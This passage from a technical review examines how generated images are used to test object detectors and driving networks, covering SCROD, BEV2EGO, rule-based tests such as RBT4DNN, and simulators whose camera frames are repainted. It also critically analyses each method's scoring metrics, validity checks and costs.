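2. Control: a ControlNet that follows the car's edges repaints it in the colour named in the prompt.
3. Rotate: after a second cut-out, a diffusion model called Zero-1-to-3 redraws the car from another angle, using only the one picture.
4. Outpaint: the program shrinks the car and places it in the frame, and an inpainting model fine-tuned with LoRA paints a street around it. A tester who wants to exclude the influence of scenery can use a plain colour instead.
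5. Detect: the detector runs on the result.

Generating one image takes just under a minute on a data-centre GPU. The team made 16 versions of each combination, with different seeds, and found consistent, oddly specific errors. On a plain grey background, Faster R-CNN labelled a small sports car at one angle as an airplane in every image. A second detector, RetinaNet, made mistakes on 4% of the same images, and a third, YOLOv5x6, made none. Similar errors occurred with painted street backgrounds.

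| Detector | Scene | Wrong label | Change | Label after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Purple SUV on a foggy beach | Bus, 16 of 16 | Shrunk 2 times instead of 4.5 | Car, 13 of 16 |
| FCOS | Purple coupé on a foggy street | Suitcase, 16 of 16 | Turned by 10° | Car, 16 of 16 |
| RetinaNet | Orange smart car on a rainy lawn | Truck or bus, 16 of 16 | Black instead of orange | Car |

Boreiko and colleagues argue that the generator cannot have caused the errors, because other detectors recognised the car in the same pictures. Faster R-CNN, for instance, made no mistakes on the bus and suitcase images. This rules out pictures without a recognisable car, but not an artefact, such as an odd texture left by the rotation step, that causes errors in only one detector and that no real camera would produce.

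### From a map to a street

SCROD shows a single car, so it can't test what happens when one vehicle hides part of another. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) removed that limit with BEV2EGO, which converts an overhead map of a crossroads with two or more cars into the view of a camera on the road.

The conversion uses the standard camera matrix,

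P = K (R | −RC),

where C is the camera's position, R its orientation, and K holds the focal length f. For a camera looking straight ahead, a point X to the side, Y up and Z ahead appears at (fX/Z, fY/Z) in the image. A car twice as far away is therefore half as tall. BEV2EGO has only flat pictures of the cars and no 3D models, so it scales each picture by the same rule.

The program also has to work out which side of each car faces the camera. When two parked cars point the same way, a driver may see the rear of the one straight ahead and the side of the one alongside. In an example from Boreiko and colleagues, a car turned by 45° shows its 45° view in the centre of the picture and its 90° view after moving to the right. If the program pasted the 45° view at the new position, the car would seem to point in a different direction from the one on the map.

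Once the cars are in place, a model generates the rest of the street. The team compared four ways of doing this on 120 two-car scenes, with nine images of each. They checked whether the cars kept their outlines and pixels, and used a visual question-answering model to check for an asphalt road and the right cars in the right colours.

The plain inpainting model preserved the cars' pixels well but often extended a car into a larger vehicle. It also had no information about where the road should go, so some cars ended up in impossible places. A ControlNet trained on road masks put the road in the right place but repainted the cars, sometimes in another colour. SCROD's LoRA model altered the cars' pixels even more and had no road mask to follow, so cars could appear on trees or in the sea. A combination of the ControlNet and the inpainting model preserved the pixels about as well as inpainting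 alone, and scored best on outlines and on the questions about the scene.

### Why the score uses a median

For the main test, the team generated 10,800 images, using nine seeds for each of 1,200 two-car scenes. They placed the cars close together so that one could hide part of the other.

They scored the detectors with a measure of their own, the Mean Median Score (MMS). For image j of a scene, take all the boxes that overlap the true box with an IoU of at least γᵢ, and let pᵢⱼ be the highest confidence in "car" among them, or zero if there are none. The score for the scene is

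MMS = (1/n) Σᵢ [ 1 − medianⱼ(pᵢⱼ) ],

where n is the number of IoU thresholds. The team used ten, from 0.50 to 0.95, and also reported the score at 0.50 alone. Zero is perfect, and 1 means that the detector had no confidence in the car at all.

Two invented scenes show what the median does at a single threshold.

| Scene | Confidence in "car" for nine seeds, sorted | 1 − median | 1 − mean |
|---|---|---|---|
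| A | 0.05, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.00, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

In scene A, one image went wrong, perhaps because the generator smeared the car. That image nearly doubles the score if the mean is used but does not change the median. In scene B, the detector does badly on seven of nine seeds, and the score is high. If the boxes in scene A fit loosely and the median confidence drops to 0.60 at a stricter threshold, the average score over the two thresholds is (0.10 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.25.

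Because the score is a median over nine seeds, a car that the detector misses on four of them can score as well as one it never misses, even though a 44% miss rate would be a serious safety concern. The median also does not help when all nine images contain the same defect, such as a badly rotated car.

### The best detector on paper

The ranking by MMS differed from the ranking on COCO. The last two columns give the score at an IoU of 0.50 as a percentage, where lower is better.

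| Detector | COCO, mAP | MMS, two cars | MMS, three cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 | 31.7 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 | 23.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7 | 11.2 | 16.1 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 | 41.7 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 | 53.1 |

YOLOv5x6 had the best standard score of the five detectors, yet its MMS was nearly three times that of Faster R-CNN. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that testers should examine weak subgroups as well as averages. The conclusion is sound, but the table supports it less strongly than it seems to, because MMS adds up missing confidence rather than counting missed cars. A detector that finds every car with a confidence of 0.70 scores 30, even though it misses none at a cut-off of 0.50. Some of the gap may therefore come from YOLOv5x6 assigning lower confidence to cars it does find. Resolution may matter too, since its developers trained it on images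 1,280 pixels wide and the published example scenes are at most 512 pixels wide. In the SCROD tests on plain backgrounds, which counted wrong answers instead, YOLOv5x6 had an average error rate of 7% and Faster R-CNN 27%.

Comparing scores within one detector avoids the confidence problem. Faster R-CNN scored 5.0 on grey sedans and 28.2 on white ones. It scored 26.0 on black sports cars but only 8.5 on black SUVs, so black paint alone doesn't explain the higher score. Across all ten detectors in the extended study, black sports cars were the hardest combination on average and blue sedans the easiest. However, the 1,200 scenes are spread over 55 combinations of type and colour, so each score is based on only about 44 cars and small differences mean little.

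Hiding slightly more of a car can make a detector miss it entirely. YOLOv5n, the smallest model, detected a blue coupé partly hidden by a red sports car with 32% confidence, which fell to zero when slightly more of the coupé was hidden. YOLOv5x6 handled that scene correctly but labelled a half-hidden sports car on a snowy street as a boat. Faster R-CNN made the same mistake with a black sports car behind a green SUV near a lake, and a change of colour corrected it.

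To test whether real images produce the same pattern, the team cut cars out of photographs and slid one in front of another, producing 600 frames on six backgrounds. They compared MMS on these composites with MMS on generated cars seen from the side. Averaged over degrees of occlusion, the rank correlation was 0.91 for the five detectors in the table and 0.66 for all ten. The check covers only side views and occlusion, and the composites are edited pictures. It does not show whether the colour, angle or background errors would occur on a real road.

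### Adding pedestrians to real streets

A diffusion model can also paint a person into a real street, rather than a street around a car, so that most of the image remains a photograph. *Exploiting CLIP Self-Consistency to Automate Image Augmentation for Safety Critical Scenarios* (Gannamaneni, Klein and colleagues, 2024) does this with Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The program finds a free patch of road or pavement and places a pose skeleton in it. A ControlNet then guides an inpainting model to paint a person in that pose. The prompt specifies age, gender, skin colour, shirt colour and whether the person is walking or running, which gives 112 combinations.

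Diffusion models often get an object's attributes wrong, and Song and colleagues warn that text prompts may be unreliable when a test depends on those exact attributes. Gannamaneni and colleagues filter the generated images with CLIP, whose text encoder also processes the prompt. CLIP classifies each of the five attributes in the finished image, and the program keeps the image only if all five match the prompt.

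The filter reduced 1,439 pictures to 649. People checked a tenth of each set and found the requested pedestrian in 69.2% of the pictures before filtering and 87.5% after. The team describes this gain of 18 percentage points as an improvement of about 25%, which is the relative increase. The filter also discarded about four in ten of the pictures that people had judged correct.

Those losses were uneven. CLIP recognised the shirt colour in only 5% of the pictures meant to show a brown shirt, so the filter removed almost all pedestrians in brown from the test set, although a brown shirt against asphalt and tree trunks is an ordinary sight. Whatever the reason for CLIP's answers, such a filter can remove some of the people that a detector would also find difficult, so a tester should compare how often each attribute appears before and after filtering.

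The team ran segmentation models, not object detectors, on the images and judged the output by eye because the new pedestrians had no ground-truth masks. A strong model segmented the pedestrians cleanly, but a weaker model and an older one made errors even on unobstructed people directly ahead. The study doesn't report failure rates.

### Unusual objects and newer detectors

Open-vocabulary detectors look for whatever a text prompt names, so a driving system could in principle prompt one to find any "object on the street". In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested four of these detectors, with Faster R-CNN for comparison. They used Stable Diffusion to make 20 versions of each of 179 photographs of real obstacles on roads, replacing the obstacle with a strange hybrid of things named by up to four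 random dictionary words. They then removed failed attempts by hand.

| Detector and its prompt | Real obstacles missed | Generated obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, "object" | 14% | 16% |
| Grounding DINO, "object on the street" | 9% | 26% |
| YOLO-World, "object on the street" | 26% | 49% |
| Faster R-CNN, no prompt | 79% | 38% |

Grounding DINO missed generated obstacles about as often as real ones with one prompt, but nearly three times as often with a slightly longer prompt. Faster R-CNN performed better on generated obstacles than on real ones, so testing it only on generated ones would have made it look twice as good as it was. Tests with generated obstacles can evidently either overestimate or underestimate a detector's performance.

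Whether a detector missed an object depended more on the object's position than on its kind. The team made four versions of the dataset with different inpainting settings, and misses concentrated in the same photographs each time, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between versions. They then inpainted random objects at 2,000 places along the road in individual photographs. Grounding DINO consistently missed objects in some areas and always found them in others. The misses still clustered when every object was a robot. The locations of these clusters changed with the photograph, the detector and the prompt, so there is no single blind spot to fix.

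Clusters could also arise if an inpainting model does worse in some places, such as deep shadow. The comparison with real obstacles suggests that this is not the whole explanation, since misses per photograph on the generated sets correlated with misses on the real set at 0.44 to 0.61.

In the other recent study, *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) examined vehicle detection in aerial images and went a step further by acting on their diagnosis. They generated 5,453 images with Google's Imagen 3, covering 304 combinations of scene, season and weather, and tested three detector designs, each trained separately on three real datasets. Urban scenes were a weak point in all nine cases and industrial scenes in seven.

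The team then collected about 2,000 real images of each type of scene that the detectors handled poorly and retrained the detectors. Average precision rose in eight of the nine cases, by up to 13 points. When the team instead added the same number of images from unrelated datasets, two of the three designs got worse on most scenes. The team measured the gains on the same generated images that had revealed the weakness, so the gains show that the diagnosis was consistent, but not how much the detectors improved on real images.

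Labelling took the most work. Two vision-language models proposed the boxes, and human checkers approved only 58.5% of them. A vehicle that both models overlooked has no box, so a detector that correctly finds it is scored as raising a false alarm.

Neither study includes a detector newer than 2024.

### From a missed car to a wrong action

None of these tests included a controller. A braking controller may react differently to errors that count the same in MMS. If a detector labels a car as a bus, the controller should still brake, because both are obstacles. If the detector labels the car as a suitcase or a boat, the result depends on whether the planner discards classes that don't belong in traffic.

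Missing a car behind another one is often harmless because the controller is already braking, but checking objects one at a time can be misleading. Pham Cong and colleagues point out that when two objects each justify hard braking, removing either one leaves the action unchanged, but removing both may change it. A tester should therefore give the planner the detector's complete output and compare the resulting action with the one it chooses for the true layout. BEV2EGO suits this test well because its map records every car's position.

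Single images can't show how long a detection error would last. Many SCROD errors disappeared after a turn of 10° or a change in size, and both happen constantly as a car approaches. Such an error might last only a few frames, which a tracker would bridge, or long enough to matter.

*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll et al., 2024) tests the planner with simulated detection errors instead of generated images. It trains a model on a camera-based detector's recorded mistakes, including misses, misplaced boxes and duplicates of the same car at different distances. Given a true traffic scene, the model produces a plausible set of faulty detections. A search then looks for the set most likely to make the planner choose a path that ends in a collision.

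These errors raised the collision rate of a planner trained to imitate human drivers by up to 85%, and some of the harmful ones were minor. The search looks for the worst plausible case, so the figure measures how fragile the planner is and doesn't predict how often it would crash. The harmful errors show which cars, positions and kinds of mistake would be worth reproducing in generated scenes when testing with images.

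## Turning a written driving rule into test images

A scene's layout determines what a detector should report, but not what a controller should do. Traffic law fills part of that gap. It seldom prescribes an exact steering angle or acceleration, but it forbids some actions, and a test can check for those. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, write each rule in a fixed form:

If *precondition*, then the network shall *postcondition*.

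The precondition describes a scene and becomes the prompt for an image generator. The postcondition limits the network's output and becomes the oracle.

Without a written rule, a tester can only look for inconsistency. For instance, *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) counts a failure when an image classifier changes its answer after a small edit, or when two classifiers disagree, but it doesn't treat a changed answer as a definite error. The weather rule in DeepRoad also checks only for consistency. A traffic rule applies to a single image and needs no original for comparison.

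### From the Virginia Code to a test

Section 46.2-816 of the Virginia Code forbids following another vehicle too closely. The state's driver's manual gives the following distance as two, three or four seconds. Mozumder and colleagues derived rule S1 from this section: the network shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The oracle is one line of code that checks whether the network's acceleration output is zero or less.

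The rule, S1, is deliberately weaker than the law. The team chose 10 metres to be shorter than any lawful following distance, and the rule forbids accelerating but does not require the car to brake. Any violation of S1 should therefore also violate the law, but a network that passes may still follow too closely.

That reasoning holds only above 18 km/h, the speed at which a car covers 10 metres in two seconds. In a slower queue, a 10-metre gap satisfies the two-second rule, and a driver moving off behind another car has to accelerate. A single image shows neither vehicle's speed, so some violations of S1 may be lawful driving.

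The precondition is much harder to check than the postcondition. Nobody can write "in the same lane" as a formula over the pixels of a 900 by 256 image, because lane lines may be solid, dashed, worn, curved or in shadow. RBT4DNN instead learns the connection between words and images from labelled examples.

### Labelling the images with scene graphs

The examples are 10,885 images from a forward-facing camera on a car in one town of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each comes with a scene graph, which lists the vehicles, lanes and traffic lights in the image and the relations between them.

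Starting from the car carrying the camera, a program follows every path through the graph and turns each path into a phrase. For example, if the graph records that the car is in lane 1, lane 2 is to the left of lane 1, and vehicle 17 is in lane 2, the program labels vehicle 17 as "in the lane to the left". The phrases come from a fixed glossary, and each is either true or false of an image. Distances fall into bands, so "within 10 metres" is true if a vehicle is within 4 metres, between 4 and 7, or between 7 and 10.

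To find the images that satisfy S1, the program keeps those in which one vehicle has all three labels: within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane.

Ordinary photographs have no scene graphs, so Mozumder and colleagues label them by asking a vision-language model a yes-or-no question about each glossary term. They tried this on portraits, with rules such as "if the person is wearing eyeglasses and a hat, the network shall report eyeglasses". Generators trained on the model's labels produced images that matched the rules' preconditions about as often as generators trained on human labels did (95.2% against 95.5%). The source of the labels still affected the test results, since the pass rate for two of the six portrait rules fell below 90% only with the model's labels.

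### One generator for each rule

The image generator is Flux, an open text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. The team first prompted it directly with a phrase about a camera at the top of a car's windscreen, followed by the precondition. The resulting images seemed to satisfy the precondition, but the camera's vertical perspective varied between images, and some showed cars driving in the opposite direction.

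A phrase about the windscreen doesn't specify the camera's exact height, tilt or lens, and Flux's training images presumably include many views that fit the words. The network under test has only received images from one camera position, so if it accelerates towards a car in an image with a different perspective, the perspective may be the cause.

Mozumder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Flux with LoRA, separately for each rule. For S1, they trained it on the filtered images, each captioned with the text of the precondition. They compared generated images with the originals using the kernel inception distance (KID), which is lower when two sets of images are more alike. Fine-tuning reduced the KID for S1 from 0.149 with prompting alone to 0.036. On portraits, which Flux could already draw well, the same procedure with the vision-language model's labels reduced the KID by only 1.3% on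 average.

Training a LoRA for one driving rule took 82.5 minutes on average on one data-centre GPU. At that rate, a hundred rules would take about six days, which is a modest amount of computing time. Training a single LoRA for all the rules would take even less, but when the team tried this on images of handwritten digits, fewer of the generated images matched their preconditions.

### Seven rules, one driving network

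The network under test uses a common image-recognition design, ResNet34, with one output for steering and another for acceleration. The team trained it on data from CARLA. For each rule, they generated 1,000 images, ran the network on them and applied the oracle. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

| Rule | If ... | ... the network shall | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | a vehicle is within 10 m, in front and in the same lane | not accelerate | Below 90% |
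| S2 | a red or yellow light controls the car's lane | decelerate | Below 90% |
| S3 | a green light controls the lane, and no vehicle is within 10 m ahead in it | accelerate | About 89% |
| S4 | the car is in the rightmost lane and not in an intersection | not steer right | At least 99.7% |
| S5 | the car is in the leftmost lane and not in an intersection | not steer left | At least 99.7% |
| S6 | a vehicle is within 7 m in the lane to the left | not steer left | At least 99.7% |
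| S7 | a vehicle is within 7 m in the lane to the right | not steer right | At least 99.7% |

High scores on the steering rules don't necessarily mean that the network steers correctly. On a road that bends left, a car in the leftmost lane has to steer left, which S5 forbids. If the network passes nearly every S5 test, either few of the images showed such a bend or the network failed to follow it, and the oracle can't distinguish the two.

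All the oracles also use zero as their threshold, so any positive acceleration violates S1. The network's mean squared error for acceleration was 0.331, or a typical error of almost 0.6 on the scale of its training data. An output just above zero may therefore be noise, but it counts the same as hard acceleration towards the car in front.

To estimate how many images were valid, the team trained a classifier for each glossary term and ran the classifiers on the generated images. On average, 82.3% of the driving images matched their precondition, ranging from 65% to 97% across the seven rules. The true match rate may be somewhat higher, because the classifiers also rejected about 5% of held-out simulator images that did satisfy the preconditions. S5 had the lowest match rate, but when the team looked at eight of its images, four of which the classifiers had rejected, seven clearly showed the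 car in the left lane.

If an S1 image is invalid because it shows no vehicle close ahead, a network that accelerates is wrongly counted as failing, and one that holds its speed passes, but that pass is not evidence about following distance.

For the rules with pass rates below 90%, several team members independently inspected 30 randomly chosen failures each. Most of the failed S1 images did show a vehicle close ahead in the same lane. For S2 and S3, the team found problems outside the network.

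### A red light far down the road

The network violated S2 very often, and the images were valid because a red light did control the car's lane. However, the rule was too broad because it also covered distant lights, like those in the failed tests, for which a driver may not need to slow down yet.

Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a distance, such as "within 25 metres", to the precondition. That would remove the unfair failures but also weaken the test. A network that began to brake only 24 metres from the light would satisfy the narrower rule, but at 50 km/h on a wet road the car needs about 25 metres to stop and would run the light.

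### Thirty failures, all of them false

S3 requires the network to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. About 11% of the tests failed. In all 30 failures the team inspected, the generator had drawn a vehicle directly ahead within 10 metres, and the network had followed S1 by not accelerating towards it.

The training images for the S3 generator contained no vehicles that close, but some showed a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead. According to the team, the generator learned that a vehicle may be ahead but not how far away it must be. People also have trouble judging distances near the limit, because a car at 9.5 metres looks only about 10% taller than one at 10.5 metres.

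To test this explanation, the team removed every image with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and trained a new LoRA. One of 1,000 new tests failed, and its image was also invalid.

The repair also made the test easier because, with those images gone from the training set, the generator is unlikely to draw a green light with a car 20 metres ahead. That scene belongs in a test of S3, since an overcautious network might wrongly hesitate there.

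### What the false-positive rate measures

Let p be the share of tests that pass, and m the share of inspected failures whose image matches the precondition. Mozumder and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as

(1 − m) · (1 − p).

The second factor is the share of tests that fail, and the first is the share of those failures that are false. Their product is the share of all tests that end in a false failure. For S3, m is 0 because none of the 30 images matched, and the reported rate of 11.3% implies that p is 0.887:

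(1 − 0) · (1 − 0.887) = 0.113.

An engineer who receives a list of failures needs a different measure, the share of listed failures that are false (1 − m). The table applies both measures to 1,000 tests. The last two rules are invented.

| Rule | Failures | False failures | Share of all tests | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3, first generator | 113 | 113 | 11.3% | 100% |
| S3, new generator | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 100% |
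| Invented rule A | 600 | 60 | 6% | 10% |
| Invented rule B | 20 | 15 | 1.5% | 75% |

Nine out of ten failures of rule A are genuine, compared with one in four for rule B, even though rule B scores four times better on the published measure. For S3, retraining reduced the published rate by a factor of about 100, but all the failures were false both before and after. In practice, the engineer now has one image to discard instead of 113.

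The published rate can also never exceed the failure rate. A rule with a 99.7% pass rate has a published rate of at most 0.3%, even if all its failures are false. The team's finding that all the rates were below 11.5% could therefore hold even if one rule, S3, produced no genuine failures.

Even with a good generator, a high share of failures can be false. Suppose a generator gets 95% of its images right and the controller is perfect. The controller passes every valid test, so any failures come from the other 5% of images. Checking failures by eye therefore becomes more important as the controller improves.

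Thirty images are also a small sample. None of the 30 showed a genuine failure, but up to about 10% of S3's 113 failures, or 11, could still be genuine at the 95% confidence level.

### Close to the training data, one frame at a time

Mozumder and colleagues designed RBT4DNN to generate realistic images that stay close to the training data, because a failure on a strange image may be misleading. They measured how closely the mix of lanes, vehicles and signals in the generated images matched the mix in the original images. Fine-tuned generators matched it much more closely than Flux did with prompts alone.

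However, every driving test resembles the same simulated town. If the recordings don't include the situation a rule describes, there are no images for training a LoRA, so the method can't test that rule. Passing S1 on these images also doesn't show how the network would behave behind a car in fog or on an unfamiliar road. Tests that repaint a simulator's camera frames produce images that differ much more from the training data.

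All the tests are open-loop and use single frames. A network can therefore fail S1 by accelerating for one frame before braking, which may be harmless, and can pass it despite braking too late, as long as it never accelerates behind another car.

### Changing what the rule leaves out

S1 does not specify the colour of the vehicle ahead, so changing that colour should not affect whether the network obeys the rule. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) bases a test on this idea, using the generators, driving network and rules from RBT4DNN.

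Testing for each rule starts with 100 images that satisfy the precondition and on which the network obeys the rule. Qwen-Image-Edit, an open model that edits images according to written instructions, then changes one feature of each image in ten ways, which gives 1,000 tests per feature. The network passed on every original, so something in the edit must have caused each new failure, although the editor may have changed more than the instruction specified.

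| Edit to the vehicle ahead, rule S1 | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Green | 39.7% |
| Green truck | 25.5% |
| Blue | 11.3% |
| Truck | 10.5% |

How many of these failures are genuine again depends on how many images were valid. According to the classifiers, 91.3% of the edited driving images still matched their preconditions. The other 8.7% or so could account for at most 8.7 percentage points of a failure rate. If the average holds for the green vehicles, at least 31% of those tests were genuine failures. For blue vehicles and trucks, invalid images could explain most of the failures.

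Green trucks caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general, so the effects of colour and type don't simply add up. The effects of some other changes nearly do. Under S5, the network failed 29.1% of the tests when the lighting changed, 26.7% when the traffic-light pole changed, and 51.3% when both changed.

Changing the whole background had the largest effect. The pass rate fell to 36.3% for S3, 14.4% for S6 and 9.7% for S5, although the network had obeyed the rule on every original image. Editing only the natural or only the man-made parts lowered the pass rate much less. Mozumder and colleagues conclude that the network isn't robust, because most of the edited images still matched their preconditions. For S3, 84.3% matched, so even if every mismatched image failed, 48% of the tests were valid images on which the network broke the rule.

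That conclusion needs qualification. The team noticed that the green light in some S3 images was hard to see even before the edit, so those images gave the network little basis for accelerating. Under S5 and S6, if the oracle keeps its threshold at zero, any leftward steering counts as a failure, so an edit only has to push the output slightly across zero. Training the network on simulator images probably contributes to the failures too, since those images contain little of the scenery that an editing model adds.

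SeFaR also covers perception modules for two kinds of rover. A segmentation network was used to find big rocks in NASA's images of Mars, and the editor added weather that was missing from the recordings. Dust storms made the network miss the rocks in 2.4% of the tests, while strong winds and sun glare caused no failures.

### Rules written by language models

People wrote all the rules in RBT4DNN, and S2 shows that even a short one can be wrong. *AutoMT* (2025) automates the rule writing. Several language models read a traffic rule and each propose a test of the form "given this driving situation, when the scene changes in this way, then the vehicle should respond in this way." A consistency check selects the best proposal, and the system adds it to a database. A vision-language model then describes an existing test case, and the system looks up a matching rule and creates the changed scene.

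These rules are metamorphic, like DeepRoad's, because each concerns a change to an existing scene. DeepRoad's requires the response to stay the same, but these can require it to change. For example, a rule might require a car on an empty road to slow down when a pedestrian appears ahead. A consistency check can catch a proposal the language models disagree on, but not a mistake they share, such as leaving out the distance to a red light.

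## Driving in a simulator whose camera frames are repainted

Baresi and colleagues ran closed-loop tests, which can show whether a wrong command would take the car off the road. A test of a written rule such as S1 can't show this because it ends after one frame. In the closed-loop tests, a driving simulator moves the car as usual, but an image generator repaints each camera frame before the controller receives it. The dust storm exists only in the images, and the simulator still determines the road, the car's position and the physics. The team preferred this to simulators that also learn the physics, because the test has to count collisions and a learned collision may be wrong.

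### One step of the loop

Most of the tests used the Udacity simulator, a simple program in which a car drives around closed tracks. One step goes as follows.

1. The simulator renders the view from the car's camera, 320 pixels wide and 160 high, and pauses.
2. An image generator repaints the frame, for example as a desert.
3. A validator compares the road in the new frame with the road in the original, and passes the frame on only if the two match.
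4. The lane-keeping network computes a steering command from the repainted frame.
5. The simulator applies the command to the car in the original world, works out its new position and renders the next frame.

The pause in step 1 means that a slow generator makes the test longer but doesn't let the car roll on without a driver.

The oracle only checks whether the car left its lane or hit something. An invalid frame can still cause a false failure, because a good controller follows the road shown in the image while the simulator keeps the original road.

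### Nine conditions out of 52

The team took its 52 conditions from an international standard for describing where automated vehicles operate. They cover weather, seasons, times of day, landscapes, cities and countries. The team left out rain and snow because both change how well the tyres grip, but it included winter, and a diffusion model prompted for winter may well add snow to the frames.

To sort the conditions by difficulty, the team trained a variational autoencoder on the driving networks' training images. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so its reconstruction error roughly measures how unusual an image is. The team generated 2,000 images of each condition, ranked the conditions by error and divided them into three groups. They then chose three conditions from each group, taking only those that fell into the same group for all three editing methods.

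- Familiar: sunny, summer, afternoon
- Intermediate: autumn, desert, winter
- Unfamiliar: dust storm, forest, night

### Checking the road

The validator uses the OC-TSS (One Class Targeted Semantic Segmentation) score. A segmentation network marks the road pixels in the original frame and in the repainted one, and the score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the two road masks agree. In a published example with a straight road, an edit that kept the road straight scored 0.983, and one that bent it to the left scored 0.732.

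The team set the threshold at 0.9 after comparing 150 simulator images, sorted by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns. They chose a strict value because keeping an invalid frame in the test does more harm than discarding a valid one.

The score comes from Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), who tested whether common image-quality measures predict how a driving network behaves in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*. They translated simulator images into realistic ones with two kinds of GAN and compared 13 existing measures with the responses of vehicle detectors and a lane-keeping network. The existing measures did not correlate consistently with those responses, but measures that they fine-tuned for the task correlated better. This supports judging the images in a lane-keeping test by the road they show. However, a mask of the road's area doesn't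 record lane markings, surface texture or colour, so a frame with a missing centre line can still score close to 1.

The three editing methods differed widely in how many frames they lost to the validator.

| Method and settings | Reconstruction error, familiar to unfamiliar | Frames rejected | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing (InstructPix2Pix; text scale 10, image scale 2) | 0.074 to 0.218 | About 48% | 895 ms |
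| Inpainting (Stable Diffusion; text scale 10, road masked) | 0.067 to 0.078 | Under 1% | 1,245 ms |
| Inpainting with refinement (ControlNet on edges; text scale 10, 50% noise) | 0.070 to 0.082 | 12% | 2,173 ms |

By the measure in the second column, inpainted images from the unfamiliar group (0.078) are hardly more unusual than instruction edits from the familiar group (0.074), so "unfamiliar" means something different for each method. An inpainted night is therefore a much milder test than an instruction-edited one, probably because inpainting leaves the road sunlit.

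### What the 3% means

Baresi and colleagues checked the validator against human judgement. They showed people 108 pairs of frames, each an original and its repainted version, and asked whether the road had the same shape and turned the same way. The validator had accepted half the pairs and rejected the rest. On 87 pairs, at least two-thirds of the participants agreed.

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
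|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 |

The study reports that the validator wrongly accepted only 3% of the images. That figure is 3 divided by all 87 judged pairs, including the 36 that the validator had thrown out. A tester needs to know how many of the accepted images are invalid, which is

3 / (48 + 3) = 5.9%.

With only 51 images, the true share could be as high as about 16% at the 95% confidence level. It may also differ between methods, each of which contributed 18 accepted images to the sample. If all three mistakes came from instruction editing, at least one in six of that method's accepted images would be invalid.

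The validator also rejected many good images. People saw the same road in 16 of the 36 pairs it rejected (44%). Baresi and colleagues treat this as the less serious error because it only wastes time, but wrong rejections could also make the test easier. If the segmentation network can't detect the road in thick dust, the validator discards the frames in which a lane-keeping network would also perform poorly.

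In a second survey, participants rated the realism of single images. They found both kinds of inpainting more realistic than instruction editing, and refined images slightly more realistic than plain inpainted ones.

### A faster generator for the drive itself

Diffusion models have two drawbacks inside a simulator. They take a second or more per frame, and because each frame starts from noise, a tree in one frame can become a house in the next. The team solved both problems with distillation, training a small, fast network (the student) to imitate a large, slow one (the teacher).

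The student was a CycleGAN, a kind of GAN that translates images from one style to another. It contains a generator G that turns simulator frames into repainted ones and a second generator F that turns them back. As in any GAN, each generator trains against a network that tries to spot its images. Training also makes the difference

‖ F(G(x)) − x ‖

small for each simulator frame x. If G erased the road, F could not easily restore it, so G has a reason to keep it.

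Baresi and colleagues trained 27 student models, one for each combination of nine conditions and three editing methods. Each learned from 2,000 pairs of original and repainted frames. A trained student always gives the same output for the same frame, so two nearly identical frames should come out looking alike, though the study doesn't measure how steady the images were. One drawback is that each student produces only one version of its condition, such as the desert, so changing the random seed no longer creates a new test.

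The controllers drove on frames from the student models, but the study reports no check of those frames. Both surveys and the rejection rates of 48%, under 1% and 12% apply to images from the diffusion models. The validator could in principle reject a student model's frame during a drive, but repainting the same frame would give the same result, and the study doesn't explain what the simulator does then.

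A student network may well avoid its teacher's occasional mistakes, since it tends to learn what most of its examples have in common. It may also add mistakes of its own; Lambertenghi and Stocco list bleeding colours, missing objects and invented details among the known faults of such networks.

Distillation also removes the main advantage of inpainting, which is that the diffusion model leaves the road's pixels unchanged. The student redraws the whole frame, so a failure on an "inpainted" drive may come from a change to the road surface as well as from the new surroundings. Baresi and colleagues published their code and data and received the conference's badge for reusable research materials, so another group could run the missing check.

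### What it costs

A test run of 2,000 steps took 15.7 minutes without repainting, or 471 milliseconds per step. The lane-keeping network took about 1 millisecond of that, and communication, image handling and logging took most of the rest.

| Frames from | Run time | Compared with no repainting |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 76.9 min | 4.9 times |
| Inpainting | 53.2 min | 3.4 times |
| Inpainting with refinement | 74.1 min | 4.7 times |
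| Distilled student | 16.0 min | About 2% longer |

Instruction editing is the fastest diffusion method per frame but the slowest per run, because 48% of its frames are rejected. It needs 1.9 attempts on average for each frame the controller receives.

The student takes 12 milliseconds per frame, against 2,173 for refinement, but the 2% leaves out training. Training 36 students, apparently including some for a second simulator, took more than 150 GPU hours, or at least four hours each, and generating 2,000 refined images takes over an hour more. A student saves just under an hour per run over refinement, so it takes about six runs to make up for that time. Each student in the study was used for only four, one per driving network. A company that retests its controller after every software update would soon save a lot of time.

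### Where the 600 failures came from

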